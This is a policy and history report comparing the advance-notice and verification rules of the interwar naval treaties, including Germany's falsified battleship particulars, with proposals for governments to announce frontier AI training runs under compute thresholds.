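# Advance Notice of Frontier AI Training Runs and the Interwar Naval Precedent

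## What are warship notices and AI training runs, and why compare them?

In arms control, advance notice means that one government tells others what it will build or test before the work starts. Between 1922 and 1939 the leading naval powers told each other about their new warships under three treaties that also limited what they could build. From 1937 some of them had to give notice and then wait before starting construction. No inspectors visited the shipyards to check. People who work on AI policy now discuss a similar exchange for the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce systems such as ChatGPT or Claude. Like warships, these runs are so expensive that few organisations can afford them, and rivals would like to know about them early. But a training run is harder to observe than a warship in a harbour, because it takes place on chips inside a building.

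### The three naval treaties

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. It capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, and other warships had to stay under 10,000 tons. The treaty also began a ten-year pause in building capital ships (*Naval Arms Control Wins*, U.S. Naval Institute, 1991). By Maurer and Maurer's count in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (2023), the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled 66 capital ships. The treaty did not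 cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. The London treaty of 1930 added those caps, and the same five powers signed it, but only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted the new totals. Japan left the next conference, and only the United States, Britain and France signed the London treaty of 1936, which dropped the caps on total tonnage but kept limits on the size and guns of each type of ship. Governments also had to send each other details of new ships, and the 1936 treaty required them to wait four months after giving notice before starting work. The system ended when war broke out in September 1939.

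The treaties measured a ship's size by its standard displacement, which was its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. Construction formally began when the keel was laid. Governments had to tell each other that date, and under the 1936 treaty they could not lay the keel until the four months' notice was up. Standard displacement, the keel date and the small number of ships all gave negotiators something definite to write down. The Washington text names every capital ship that each of the five navies could keep, with its tonnage, and the lists total seventy ships on three printed pages.

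### What a training run is

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. The model predicts part of the data, such as the next word of a text, and the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of data. A training run is any computation that produces a model in this way or substantially changes one, and a frontier run is one at or near the largest scale anyone has attempted.

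*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) described such runs as using thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time. The chips usually sit together in a data centre because they have to keep exchanging results. This long first phase is called pre-training. It is followed by post-training, in which developers use further runs, traditionally much smaller, to teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems or refuse certain requests. They test the model along the way and again before release. Using the finished model to answer a user's question, called inference, takes very little computation compared with training.

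"Compute" is the field's word for computing power, and people use it both for the chips that somebody owns and for the operations that the chips have performed. The unit for operations is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The totals are so large that writers give them in powers of ten, so that 1e26 FLOP means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. (The same letters with a final S often stand for operations per second, which is a speed and says nothing about how long a run lasted.)

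Sixteen H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022, would need about a week to perform 1e22 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. At that rate, a run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy 16,000 H100s for ten weeks. A gigawatt-scale data centre draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies. The fastest planned construction time for one is twelve months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took around four months, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

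A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer must report a run or a model, or may not proceed. Its defenders agree that it is crude. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, treat it as a filter that picks out the models deserving a closer look, and warn that it gives no precise indication of how harmful a model may be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts also disagree on whether the total should cover pre-training alone or include the compute used in post-training and use. The navies had a similar problem in deciding whether fuel and boiler water counted toward a ship's displacement, and they solved it by defining the term.

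### Limits, notices, verification and accident warnings

Much confusion in this subject comes from running together four things that governments might agree on.

A limit forbids something. The 35,000-ton ceiling was a limit, and so is a ban on training runs above some number of FLOP.

A government that has promised only to announce its battleships or training runs can still build or run as many as it likes. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls this kind of bargain reciprocal warning. He considers it weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, since each side can go on developing while surprise becomes less harmful. He says two states will want the exchange if neither expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If a big enough lead in AI would be decisive, the state that is ahead has little reason to announce anything.

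Verification is the means by which others check that a notice is true and complete, or that a state is respecting a limit. How much verification is enough is a political judgement, which Daley illustrates with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators argued over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

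An accident warning concerns something that has already gone wrong, or is going wrong now. The Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington belongs here, as does the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced with China in September 2026. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which the think tank published a week before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, favours crisis channels of this sort precisely because they constrain nobody. A state could run one faithfully for years without ever disclosing what it planned to train next. (Daley's "warning" is a notice in the present sense, which does not help the vocabulary.)

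Real proposals tend to mix these elements, as the 2025 draft treaty does. One version appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superhuman AI. Article IV bans training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training runs above 1e23. For runs between 1e22 and 1e24, a state must report to an international agency before starting, and must hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency may then monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Runs below 1e22 don't have to be reported.

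Reports in the middle band resemble the naval notices, but their conditions make them applications for a licence. If the agency does not respond within thirty days, the run is approved, but the agency can extend the period as often as it likes and can refuse a run if it does not get enough access to the data. It also keeps the reports to itself unless it finds a violation, so a rival government would normally learn nothing from them. The naval powers sent details of their ships directly to each other and needed nobody's consent for a ship within the limits. Daley's own test case, an American–Chinese agreement to declare every run above a set size, is closer to the naval practice, but a run may still go ahead only if the state has declared it and submits to monitoring.

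### Runs, chips and capabilities

A government that agreed to give notice would still have to decide what to report. It could report when and where a training run will start and roughly how many FLOP it will take. It could report acquisitions of compute, meaning chip purchases and data centre construction. Or it could report a model's capabilities, such as whether it can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers.

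Data centres, training runs and capabilities become known at different times. A data centre takes months to build, so others can learn of it well before any run that will use it starts. But the same building can be used to train one large model, train twenty small ones or answer customers' questions, so it is closer to a shipyard than to a ship. A run has a planned start and a planned size, which correspond most closely to the laying of a warship's keel and its displacement. Capabilities become known last, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it once it is at least partly trained. A government can forecast capabilities earlier, but it would be giving others a guess.

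The difficulty is that rivals mostly care about capability. The commentary on the 2025 draft treaty acknowledges that limiting training by what the resulting system can do would be preferable, and that counting operations is a substitute. The relationship between operations and capability also changes over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If something similar holds for today's models, 1e25 FLOP produces a more capable system each year. Naval architects also improved their designs between the wars, but a 35,000-ton ship could still carry only a limited number of big guns.

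### Who has compared AI with the naval treaties

Writers on AI have cited the naval treaties several times, for different purposes. The 2025 draft treaty cites the Washington Treaty in a note, as a precedent for listing by name the ships to be scrapped. Its published version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), relies on tracking chips and checking their use, which is very different from anything the navies did. Finke searches other agreements for ways to end a cap on compute, including the Washington Treaty, which he considers relevant because it set numerical limits on weapons that nobody had yet built. He also recommends a four-month notice period, the same length as the naval wait of 1936, based partly on how fast a data centre can be built. But his notice announces that a state is leaving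 the agreement, not that it plans a training run.

Lamberth and Scharre count the naval agreements of 1922, 1930 and 1936 among the attempts to control industrial-age weapons that most resemble the present problem with military AI. They conclude that states did best when they restricted particular weapons rather than the underlying science, preferably by features that others could see from outside. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the Washington Treaty as a pause on a strategic technology that held for a time and was followed by a surge of building. The commenter says this came from skimming Wikipedia, so the comment shows little more than that people are drawing the analogy.

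R Street uses the treaty as a warning. It says Japan left the system in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies found they had spent years planning around limits their adversary no longer recognised. This is a fair objection to limits but a weaker one to notices, because Japan's departure was public and a notice does not restrict what anyone builds.

Most borrowing in AI policy comes from sources other than the interwar naval treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites two American–Soviet missile agreements and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as examples of treaties that researchers on military AI draw on. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as the model for a speed limit on AI in his September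 2026 essay. Daley draws on the nuclear test ban. Maurer and Maurer, who know the naval history best, apply it to nuclear weapons.

Neither these works nor a wider, non-exhaustive search turned up a proposal to copy the warship notices for AI, so this report treats the notices as a precedent and has to justify the comparison itself. The comparison is worth making because the naval powers tried, for most of two decades and with real fleets at stake, to tell their rivals what they were building without inspections, which AI diplomacy has so far mostly only discussed. R Street states the case against it: "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." That argument is about parameters, which R Street says nobody can count in a way that tracks capability. The proposals described above count operations instead, which a developer can at least estimate before a run begins.

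## What did the naval treaties require governments to announce?

The duty to announce warships grew unevenly, from a single paragraph in 1922 to eleven articles in 1936. The 1930 treaty covered many more ships but let governments report them up to a month after laying the keel. The 1936 treaty required governments to describe a ship four months before starting to build it.

| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
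|---|---|---|---|
| Ships for a government's own navy | Replacement capital ships and aircraft carriers | Most cruisers, destroyers and submarines | All of these types |
| When the details were due | "Promptly" | Within a month after laying the keel, and again after completion | Four months before laying the keel, and again after completion |
| Guns | Nothing | Calibre of the largest | Number and calibre of all guns of 3 inches or more |
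| Compulsory wait | None | None | Four months |

### The notices of 1922 and 1930

The Washington Treaty's rules for replacing old ships (Chapter II, Part 3, Section I(b)) required each power to "communicate promptly" five items to the others, according to the official British text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). These were: the names of the capital ships and carriers it meant to replace, the date it authorised the new ones, the date it laid each keel, the standard displacement and main dimensions of each new ship, and the date each ship was completed, with its displacement and dimensions at that time. The dimensions were length and beam (width) at the waterline and mean draught (the depth of the hull below the water).

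The treaty required prompt notice but set no deadline. Governments approve battleships before building them, so notice of an authorisation would normally give the other powers some warning, but a government could lay the keel the next day. The list also left out guns, which is odd because the treaty limited them.

Notices mattered less in 1922 because the treaty contained a timetable. According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, once the ten-year pause ended in November 1931, the powers could start replacing a ship no sooner than seventeen years after completing it. France and Italy had exceptions that let them begin new ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Anyone who read the treaty could therefore work out years ahead when a rival might start building, and the notices showed only whether it had.

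The treaty set no timetable for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and governments did not have to report the ones they built for themselves. But they had to report any warship their yards built for a country outside the treaty, including the contract date, the date the keel was laid and the ship's measurements (Article XVI). For example, Britain had to notify the other powers if it built a destroyer for Brazil, but not if it built an identical one for the Royal Navy.

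Article 10 of the 1930 treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed most of that gap. Within a month after laying the keel of a cruiser, destroyer or submarine, a government had to send the date, the ship's class, its standard displacement, its length, beam and draught, and the calibre of its largest gun. It had to send these details again within a month after completion. Capital ships and carriers stayed under the Washington rules. Article 10 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, most support ships, and slow, lightly armed vessels of up to 2,000 tons.

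The negotiators put Article 10 in a part of the treaty that France and Italy could ratify without accepting the new caps on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A government could therefore agree to report these ships and still build as many as it liked.

### What the 1936 treaty added

In January 1936, a conference committee adopted the outline of the new system, under which governments would send full details of each design before work began. *Sub-Committee's Report Adopted*, a news report from the time by British Official Wireless, said the hope was to remove suspicion, which it called an important cause of competitive building. It contrasted the new system with the existing practice of sending design details after a ship was completed. That slightly exaggerates the change, since Article 10 already required governments to send the main measurements soon after the keel was laid.

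A month later, Franklin Roosevelt was still considering a much simpler gentleman's agreement, which Hull (1936) relayed in *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation*. Britain, France, Italy, the United States and, through Britain, Germany would announce every decision to lay down a naval vessel of more than 100 tons. They could then invite Japan to do the same. The proposal had no waiting period and no list of particulars.

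The powers chose the detailed version, which fills Part III of the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. In July 1937, a British minister told the House of Commons that advance notification was "a new feature in a naval treaty" (Hansard, 1937). The requirement covered capital ships, carriers, submarines and "light surface vessels", which included cruisers and destroyers. For gunboats, transports and similar vessels, each government only had to send a list and update it every January.

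A government had to notify the other governments twice before starting a ship. The first notice was an annual programme, due in the first four months of the calendar year, that gave the number of ships it intended to build in each category and the calibre of each ship's largest gun (Article 12(a)). The programme did not have to give the ships' displacement. It did have to list any ships left over from earlier programmes that the government still meant to start (Article 15). A government could not lay down a ship that had never appeared in a programme (Article 17). These articles did not limit how many ships it could list, but once it had sent the list, it could not start more ships than that during the year.

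Then, at least four months before laying each keel, it had to send fifteen particulars of the ship (Article 12(b)):

- name or designation, and category;
- standard displacement, length, beam and draught;
- designed horsepower, designed speed, type of machinery and type of fuel;
- number and calibre of guns of 3 inches and above, approximate number of smaller guns, and number of torpedo tubes;
- whether the ship could lay mines, and roughly how many aircraft it would carry.

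The list omits the ship's range, the yard that would build it, and its armour, although armour thickness largely determines what a battleship can survive. Naval architects had to settle most of the fifteen listed items before construction could begin, so governments could report those in advance without guessing. It is less clear whether an AI developer knows as much about a model before training it.

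The announced dimensions could also be used to check the announced displacement. The treaty defined a ton as 2,240 pounds, which is the weight of about 35 cubic feet of sea water. A battleship's hull fills very roughly 60 per cent of a box with the same length, beam and draught, so a hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide with a draught of 30 feet would displace around 36,000 tons. A government that wanted to understate a ship's displacement by much would therefore have to falsify at least one dimension too, or leave a discrepancy that foreign naval architects could find with simple arithmetic.

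The receiving governments had to keep this information confidential until the sender published it (Article 11(3)). They could plan around a rival's programme but could not use it in public argument, and countries outside the treaty were not supposed to see it. Legislatures could also be left uninformed. During the debate on the British bill to implement the treaty, an MP quoted in Hansard asked for a direct answer on whether the House would be told when a party gave notice that it was departing from the terms.

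To send accurate notices, governments needed information from private shipbuilders. According to Hansard, Earl Stanhope, one of the treaty's British signatories, told the House of Lords on 26 July 1937 that firms needed an Admiralty licence before they could start a warship and had to give the Admiralty full particulars. Parliament had passed Acts requiring this for the two earlier treaties, and the new bill did the same for the third. The British government could therefore check what its own shipbuilders reported, but no foreign government could check the information Britain passed on.

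### A battleship announced on 30 April

Article 13 prohibited a government from laying a keel until four months after both the programme and the particulars had reached all the other parties. Suppose Britain planned a battleship in 1938 and gave both documents to the American and French embassies in London on 30 April. Delivery to a country's diplomats in the sender's capital counted as delivery to its government, so the four months began that day. The treaty defined a month as thirty days, so Britain could lay the keel after 120 days, from about 28 August.

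Suppose the Admiralty then changed the ship's main guns and notified the other governments on 1 July. Under Article 16, an important change to the particulars started a new four-month period, so the earliest date would have moved to about 29 October. Another important change notified on 28 October would have moved it to about 25 February 1939.

Once the keel was laid, a design change no longer required any delay. The government only had to report important alterations the following January (Article 12(e)). If the Admiralty had laid the keel on 28 August and changed the guns a week later, it could have kept building and told the other governments in January. The size and gun limits still applied, but within them a government had a reason to wait until construction had begun before changing the design.

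The four-month wait also applied only to laying the keel. No article stopped a government from ordering guns, armour plate and engines during that time, so it could use much of the wait to prepare. The wait most disadvantaged whichever country could otherwise build fastest.

A ship left out of the annual programme faced a much longer delay. If the Admiralty decided in May 1938 that it wanted another cruiser, it could not declare the ship until January 1939 or lay the keel until about 1 May. The same rule limited how a government could respond to another's programme. If France had already sent its own programme when it learned of the British battleship on 30 April, it could redesign ships that it had declared but not begun, but it could not ordinarily add a ship until the next year. This gave each government some reason to wait for the others' programmes before sending its own.

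Part III also kept governments from avoiding the wait by buying or converting ships. A government had to declare the purchase of a finished or half-finished warship four months before acquiring it (Article 14), and give the same notice before converting a ship from one category to another (Article 12(f)). When its shipyards took an order from a country outside the treaty, it had to report the contract promptly and the fifteen particulars as soon as possible, but the foreign customer did not have to wait (Article 18). A country that rents its data centres to foreign AI developers is in a similar position to a country whose shipyards took such orders.

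The negotiators intended the system to begin on 1 January 1937, the day after the older treaties expired, but it needed every signatory's ratification and did not come into force until the end of July. Until 1 July, a protocol covered part of the gap, under which governments were to send a shorter notice after laying a keel. During the treaty's first four months, a government could lay down ships from its first programme without waiting, provided that it sent the particulars within a month of the treaty's entry into force (Article 21). The four-month wait therefore had little effect before late November 1937, less than two years before the war.

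### Ways out of the treaty

Japan and Italy had not signed, so the three remaining powers could not be sure the limits would stay tolerable. They wrote several escape clauses into the treaty, and each required some kind of notice.

A party at war could suspend any or all of its obligations if it thought its naval defence required this (Article 24), but it had to tell the other parties promptly which ones it was suspending. The other parties would then consult, and if they could not agree, each could suspend its own obligations too.

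Article 25, the escalator clause, applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a capital ship, carrier or submarine that exceeded the treaty's limits on size or guns. A party that wanted to respond had to notify the other parties exactly how far it proposed to depart from the limits and why. The parties would then try to keep the departures small. Unless they agreed otherwise, all of them were free of the size and gun limits from three months after the first notification until the treaty expired at the end of 1942. They could also change their programmes for the current year. The equivalent clause in the 1930 treaty, Article 21, had let a party make an increase as soon as it gave notice.

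Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances that affected a party's security. It used the same three-month procedure but freed the party only from its current annual programme. Pierrepont Moffat of the US State Department explained in a memorandum that Article 26 allowed changes to a year's building plans, whereas the other article lifted the limits on ship design for the rest of the treaty. A party could not invoke Article 26 merely because another party was building many ships within the limits.

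Both articles cancelled the four-month wait. Once the three months were up, a government could lay keels as soon as it had sent the fifteen particulars. In the example above, a British notification under either article on 30 April would have allowed work on a new ship to begin about 29 July, a month earlier than under the ordinary procedure. Under Article 23, a government that lost a ship by accident could begin a replacement even sooner, once the other governments had received the particulars.

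The treaty suspended construction of light cruisers above 8,000 tons and of all cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches until 1943. A separate exception for cruisers allowed a party to resume building them, up to 10,000 tons, if it told the others that some power's cruiser construction threatened its security (Article 6). The others then gained the same right, and all of them still had to observe the notice rules and the waiting period.

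The 1936 treaty gave governments so many ways out that one could reasonably question how much it required of them. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, defended it to the US Senate on the ground that the older treaties had broken down because they were rigid. Davis had led the American delegation, so he had good reason to present the result favorably, but the history partly supports him. Japan could leave the Washington system only by giving two years' notice of termination, which ended the treaty for everyone. Under the 1936 rules, a government could abandon the limits and still be required to give the others a description of each new ship.

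### No inspectors and no penalties

The 1936 treaty did not provide for inspections, set no penalty for a false figure, and created no body to receive complaints or compare a finished ship with its notice. The closest thing to a check was a second set of particulars, due within a month after completion, but the same government supplied both sets. Germany, which agreed to exchange notices with Britain under a separate treaty in 1937, understated the size of its battleships.

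The treaty's escape clauses were little help against a party that cheated. Article 25 applied only to ships belonging to countries outside the treaty. If France had secretly built a 42,000-ton battleship, Britain could perhaps have claimed a change of circumstances under Article 26, but that would have released Britain only from its annual programme, not from the 35,000-ton limit. For any further release, Britain would have had to rely on the general law of treaties. The drafters seem to have worried much more about Japan, Italy and Germany than about each other.

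The escalator clause was awkward to use even against a country outside the treaty, because it depended on facts that such a country had no duty to disclose. When Washington wanted to invoke the clause over Japan's refusal to give information, Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship.

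Under Article 29, none of the treaty's provisions would set a precedent for any future treaty. The article probably protected each government's bargaining position at the next conference, much as a clause in the 1930 treaty had done. In an Additional Protocol signed the same day, the delegates still expressed hope that the system of advance notification would continue by international agreement after the treaty expired. They expressed no such hope for the limits on ships and guns, and spoke only of achieving "some further measure of reduction" if possible.

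## Did the notices reassure anyone when nobody inspected the ships?

There is little evidence that the notices calmed anyone who was worried. Britain, France and the United States exchanged them, but they had few fears about each other's fleets. Germany also exchanged notices with Britain and understated the size of its battleships, while British ministers told Parliament that the arrangement was working. Japan refused to send any notices. The British and American governments correctly concluded that Japan was building battleships above the treaty limit, but they badly underestimated the ships' size.

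### Britain, France and the United States

In June 1939, after Germany had abandoned the exchange of information, the British government explained its purpose in a memorandum to Berlin, reproduced in WW2DB's *No. 24* (1939). The memorandum describes two ways in which naval competition starts. A country may build an unusual type of ship that others feel they must answer. Or governments may not know what a rival is building, suspect that it is building a great deal, and build more themselves to match. The British said that the limits on size and guns dealt with the first problem and the exchange of information with the second.

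That division helps to separate the effect of the notices from the effect of the limits. From 1937 no treaty capped the number of ships that Britain, France or the United States could build, so an agreement could restrain a race in numbers between them only through the notices. But the three were not racing one another. They were rearming with Germany, Italy or Japan in mind, so Britain had little anxiety about French or American building for the notices to relieve.

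Ministers told Parliament that the exchange worked, though never at length. On 3 February 1937, according to Hansard, an MP asked about two new battleships, the King George V and the Prince of Wales. Sir Samuel Hoare, the First Lord of the Admiralty, replied that the House would get their particulars in the yearly return of fleets. He also explained that Britain had for years sent other governments information about ships it had laid down. It still did so with France and the United States under the protocol to the 1936 treaty, and it exchanged similar information with Germany. MPs therefore had to wait for details that foreign governments received directly. Another MP asked whether the information from abroad was generally reliable. "Yes, Sir, I think so," Hoare said. He did not explain how the Admiralty knew, and he had concluded the naval agreement with Germany as Foreign Secretary in 1935.

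The exchange did give the three governments a shared timetable and a habit of consulting. When Britain questioned Japan about its battleships in February 1938, it asked for an answer by the 20th, partly because it would soon have to tell the other treaty powers what it meant to build. British officials later suggested meeting the Americans alone, but Hull, the US Secretary of State, preferred to include the French so that nobody would think London and Washington were making a private arrangement. These governments plainly wanted to avoid alarming each other, but here they did so by consulting, and the details of their ships played little part.

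Historians have not given the notices much credit either. Hoerber (2009), in *Psychology and Reasoning in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935–1939*, argues that Britain signed its agreements with Germany as part of a long effort to limit navies by treaty and to bring Germany back among the European powers as an equal, while Hitler saw them as a step towards an alliance. Neither motive had much to do with the details the notices gave, such as a ship's draught and displacement. Hoerber also complains that earlier studies neglected the later additions to the 1935 agreement, which include the notice rules of 1937, so historians may have reached no verdict on the notices partly because they paid them little attention.

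### What Germany notified, and when

Germany joined the exchange through two agreements with Britain. In the first, the *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* of 18 June 1935 (Battleship Bismarck Website, 1935), Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's. The notes did not limit the size of individual ships or list any details for the two navies to send each other.

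A treaty record, UK Parliament's *Agreement between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom and the German* (1937), dates the second agreement to 17 July 1937. The agreement was discussed at the Nuremberg trial of Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy. According to his lawyer's summary, included in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946), it extended the main rules of the 1936 treaty to Germany, which had not signed that treaty. These rules included the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and the four months' notice.

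Germany had started to disclose its ships well before then. In July 1935 it published a list of the ships it had laid down or meant to lay down that year. On 13 November 1935 its naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, gave the Admiralty details of two battleships, the future Scharnhorst and Gneisenau. According to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), a blog post based on the attaché's file, he said they displaced 26,000 tons, carried guns of up to 28 centimetres, and measured 226 metres by 30, with a draught of 7.5 metres. He said construction had begun on 14 February 1934, 21 months before this notice. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German heavy cruisers Blücher and Admiral Hipper* (2025) records that on the same day he described those two cruisers as ships of 10,000 tons.

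In court, Raeder explained the delay by saying that navies customarily announced new types of ship "at the latest possible moment" and that Hitler had not wanted to draw attention to these two. The Treaty of Versailles still limited Germany to 10,000-ton ships in 1934, and Hitler was hoping for an agreement with Britain. Raeder accepted that any foreign expert who saw the finished ships would know at once that they were far larger than 10,000 tons. In its 1935 notice, Germany therefore disclosed something it could not have hidden much longer.

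The four-month rule never applied to the Bismarck, the best-known case, because the shipyard Blohm & Voss laid its keel in July 1936, a year before Germany accepted the rule. Battleship Bismarck Website dates the keel of its sister ship, the Tirpitz, to 2 November 1936, also before Germany accepted the rule. It is less certain when Germany sent Britain the Bismarck's particulars. Hoare told the Commons in February 1937 that Germany had supplied details of its new battleships, but he did not name them and may have meant only the Scharnhorst and the Gneisenau. The German navy had certainly chosen a figure to give out by November 1937, when its yearbook listed two battleships of 35,000 tons. By February 1938 an internal German document treated the figure as already notified.

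That document is a memorandum of 18 February 1938, printed with other papers in Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). Someone in the naval high command had set the real figures beside the ones for British use:

| Ships | Displacement given to Britain (tons) | Real displacement (tons) | Draught given to Britain (metres) | Real draught (metres) |
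|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharnhorst, Gneisenau | 26,000 | 31,300 | 7.50 | 8.55 |
| Bismarck, Tirpitz | 35,000 | 41,700 | 7.90 | 8.69 |
| Next class, "H" (three options) | 43,000, 45,000 or 46,850 | 56,200 | 7.85, 8.15 or 8.40 | 9.60 |

The Nuremberg judges described this as falsification by 20 per cent, in a passage of their judgment reproduced on the history site PHDN. The memorandum gives only one figure for each ship's length and beam, so the navy apparently reported those honestly and changed the draught to match the false displacement. This made sense because an observer can estimate length and beam from a photograph, whereas the draught is under water and changes with the load.

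Even so, the Bismarck's notified dimensions did not fit very well with her notified displacement of 35,000 tons. A box with the notified length, beam and draught has a volume of about 68,500 cubic metres. As a rough rule, a battleship's hull fills 60 per cent of such a box, which would give a displacement of about 41,500 tons. That is very close to the truth, though partly by luck, since the real hull filled about 55 per cent of a deeper box. To displace only 35,000 tons, the hull would have had to fill about 51 per cent of the notified box. A naval architect could have found that odd without being able to call it a lie, since fast ships have slimmer hulls. The shallow draught also had an innocent explanation. Raeder told the court that the river mouths on Germany's North Sea coast were shallow, so the navy had deliberately built its battleships broad.

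### Raeder's defence

Raeder did not dispute that Germany had broken the agreement. He said the navy had reported the original design figures and the ships had then grown. His designers had not built a large warship for many years, and they kept adding steel bulkheads to make the hulls harder to sink, which made the ships heavier and caused them to sit deeper in the water. He insisted that the growth had nothing to do with heavier guns.

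Part of this is plausible. According to the Battleship Bismarck Website, the designers realised early on that the armour they wanted would take the ship past 35,000 tons and thinned it to stay within the limit, so the figure was a real target at that stage. But when Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, who cross-examined Raeder for the British prosecution, asked why Germany had not written to say that the ships had come out 20 per cent heavier, Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." A government that reports a design honestly but says nothing as the ship grows still leaves the other side with a false number. An AI developer could do the same by announcing a training run and then quietly extending it.

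The memorandum also undermines the defence because it covers ships that Germany had not begun. The navy already expected the H class to displace 56,200 tons and was choosing between three lower figures to declare. One section of the high command advised that Germany should under no circumstances declare a larger tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish soon, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race. When Maxwell-Fyfe pointed to this passage, Raeder said that it concerned the future, which was true but meant that the navy was already planning its next false notice.

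His lawyer also argued that the treaty powers had removed the problem in June 1938, when they raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons. The Bismarck's real displacement fell within the new limit. This makes Maxwell-Fyfe's question harder to answer, because Germany could then have corrected the Bismarck's figure without admitting to a ship above the current limit, although it would still have had to explain the earlier figure.

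### Whether anyone believed the German figures

British ministers gave no public sign of doubt. In April 1938 Duff Cooper, Hoare's successor at the Admiralty, told an MP he was satisfied that Germany was carrying out the 1935 agreement, according to Hansard. He added that each government told the other about its programme. On 10 May 1939, Geoffrey Shakespeare answered for the Admiralty that both sides had carried out the exchange until Germany renounced it about two weeks earlier. According to Hansard, he also confirmed that Britain had received particulars of all the latest German ships, including those still being planned.

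Shakespeare's answer may have been accurate, since he was asked only whether the particulars had arrived, not whether they were true. His answer in the Commons also does not prove what naval staff thought in private. A minister who suspected Germany of cheating would have had good reasons not to say so there, such as protecting an intelligence source or preserving the agreement. Still, the newspapers repeated the official numbers. *German Navy*, a November 1937 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, cites Hector Bywater of the Daily Telegraph, who took the 35,000-ton figure from the German yearbook. The report concludes that the German programme respected the agreed ratio.

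The false figures also gave Germany more room to build under its quota. An affidavit that Raeder's lawyer submitted to the court put the quota for capital ships at 183,750 tons, based on a British total of 525,000. At their declared sizes, three older armoured ships of 10,000 tons each and four battleships came to 152,000 tons, which left room for 31,750 more, nearly another battleship. At their real sizes, using Raeder's own corrected figure of 34,000 tons for the three older ships, they came to 180,000 tons, which left only 3,750. By that count, Raeder could truthfully say that Germany had stayed inside its quota until the war. (Hoerber's list of real tonnages comes to 210,482, but it includes two very old battleships and puts several of the newer ships slightly higher.) Germany had not yet used the extra room the false figures gave it, but it could still have done so.

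A popular history excerpted on Weapons and Warfare blames Britain for allowing the Bismarck by offering Germany such a generous quota. This is a complaint about the limit, because the quota would have permitted Germany to build a battleship even if the notice had accurately described a more powerful ship.

Germany made at least one disclosure that was unwelcome and apparently sincere. The 1935 agreement limited its submarines to 45 per cent of the British tonnage, but let it exceed that limit if it gave notice and discussed the matter first. Germany gave notice on 10 December 1938 and cited the Soviet navy as a reason. Hoerber's references to the Admiralty files show that Britain replied four days later and that representatives of the two navies met in Berlin on 30 December. The procedure worked as the drafters intended, because Britain heard about the increase and could object, but there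 is no sign that the news reassured it. The Nuremberg judgment quotes two German naval historians who thought Germany had probably respected the agreement least on submarines.

### How the German exchange ended

On 27 April 1939, a few weeks after Britain guaranteed Poland's security, Germany renounced both the 35 per cent ratio and the exchange of information. The German memorandum, WW2DB's *No. 22* (1939), says the duty to exchange information naturally depended on "open confidence" between the two countries, and that this confidence no longer existed. Germany promised to keep observing the limits on the size and guns of individual ships.

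Germany conveniently kept a promise that Britain could not check and dropped the one that obliged it to keep supplying figures. The British government replied in June that limits alone would not create a feeling of mutual security, and that exchanging figures was worthwhile even between countries on bad terms because it prevented a wasteful race. It also cancelled the forecasts of future British strength that it had been giving Germany so that Germany could make full use of its quota.

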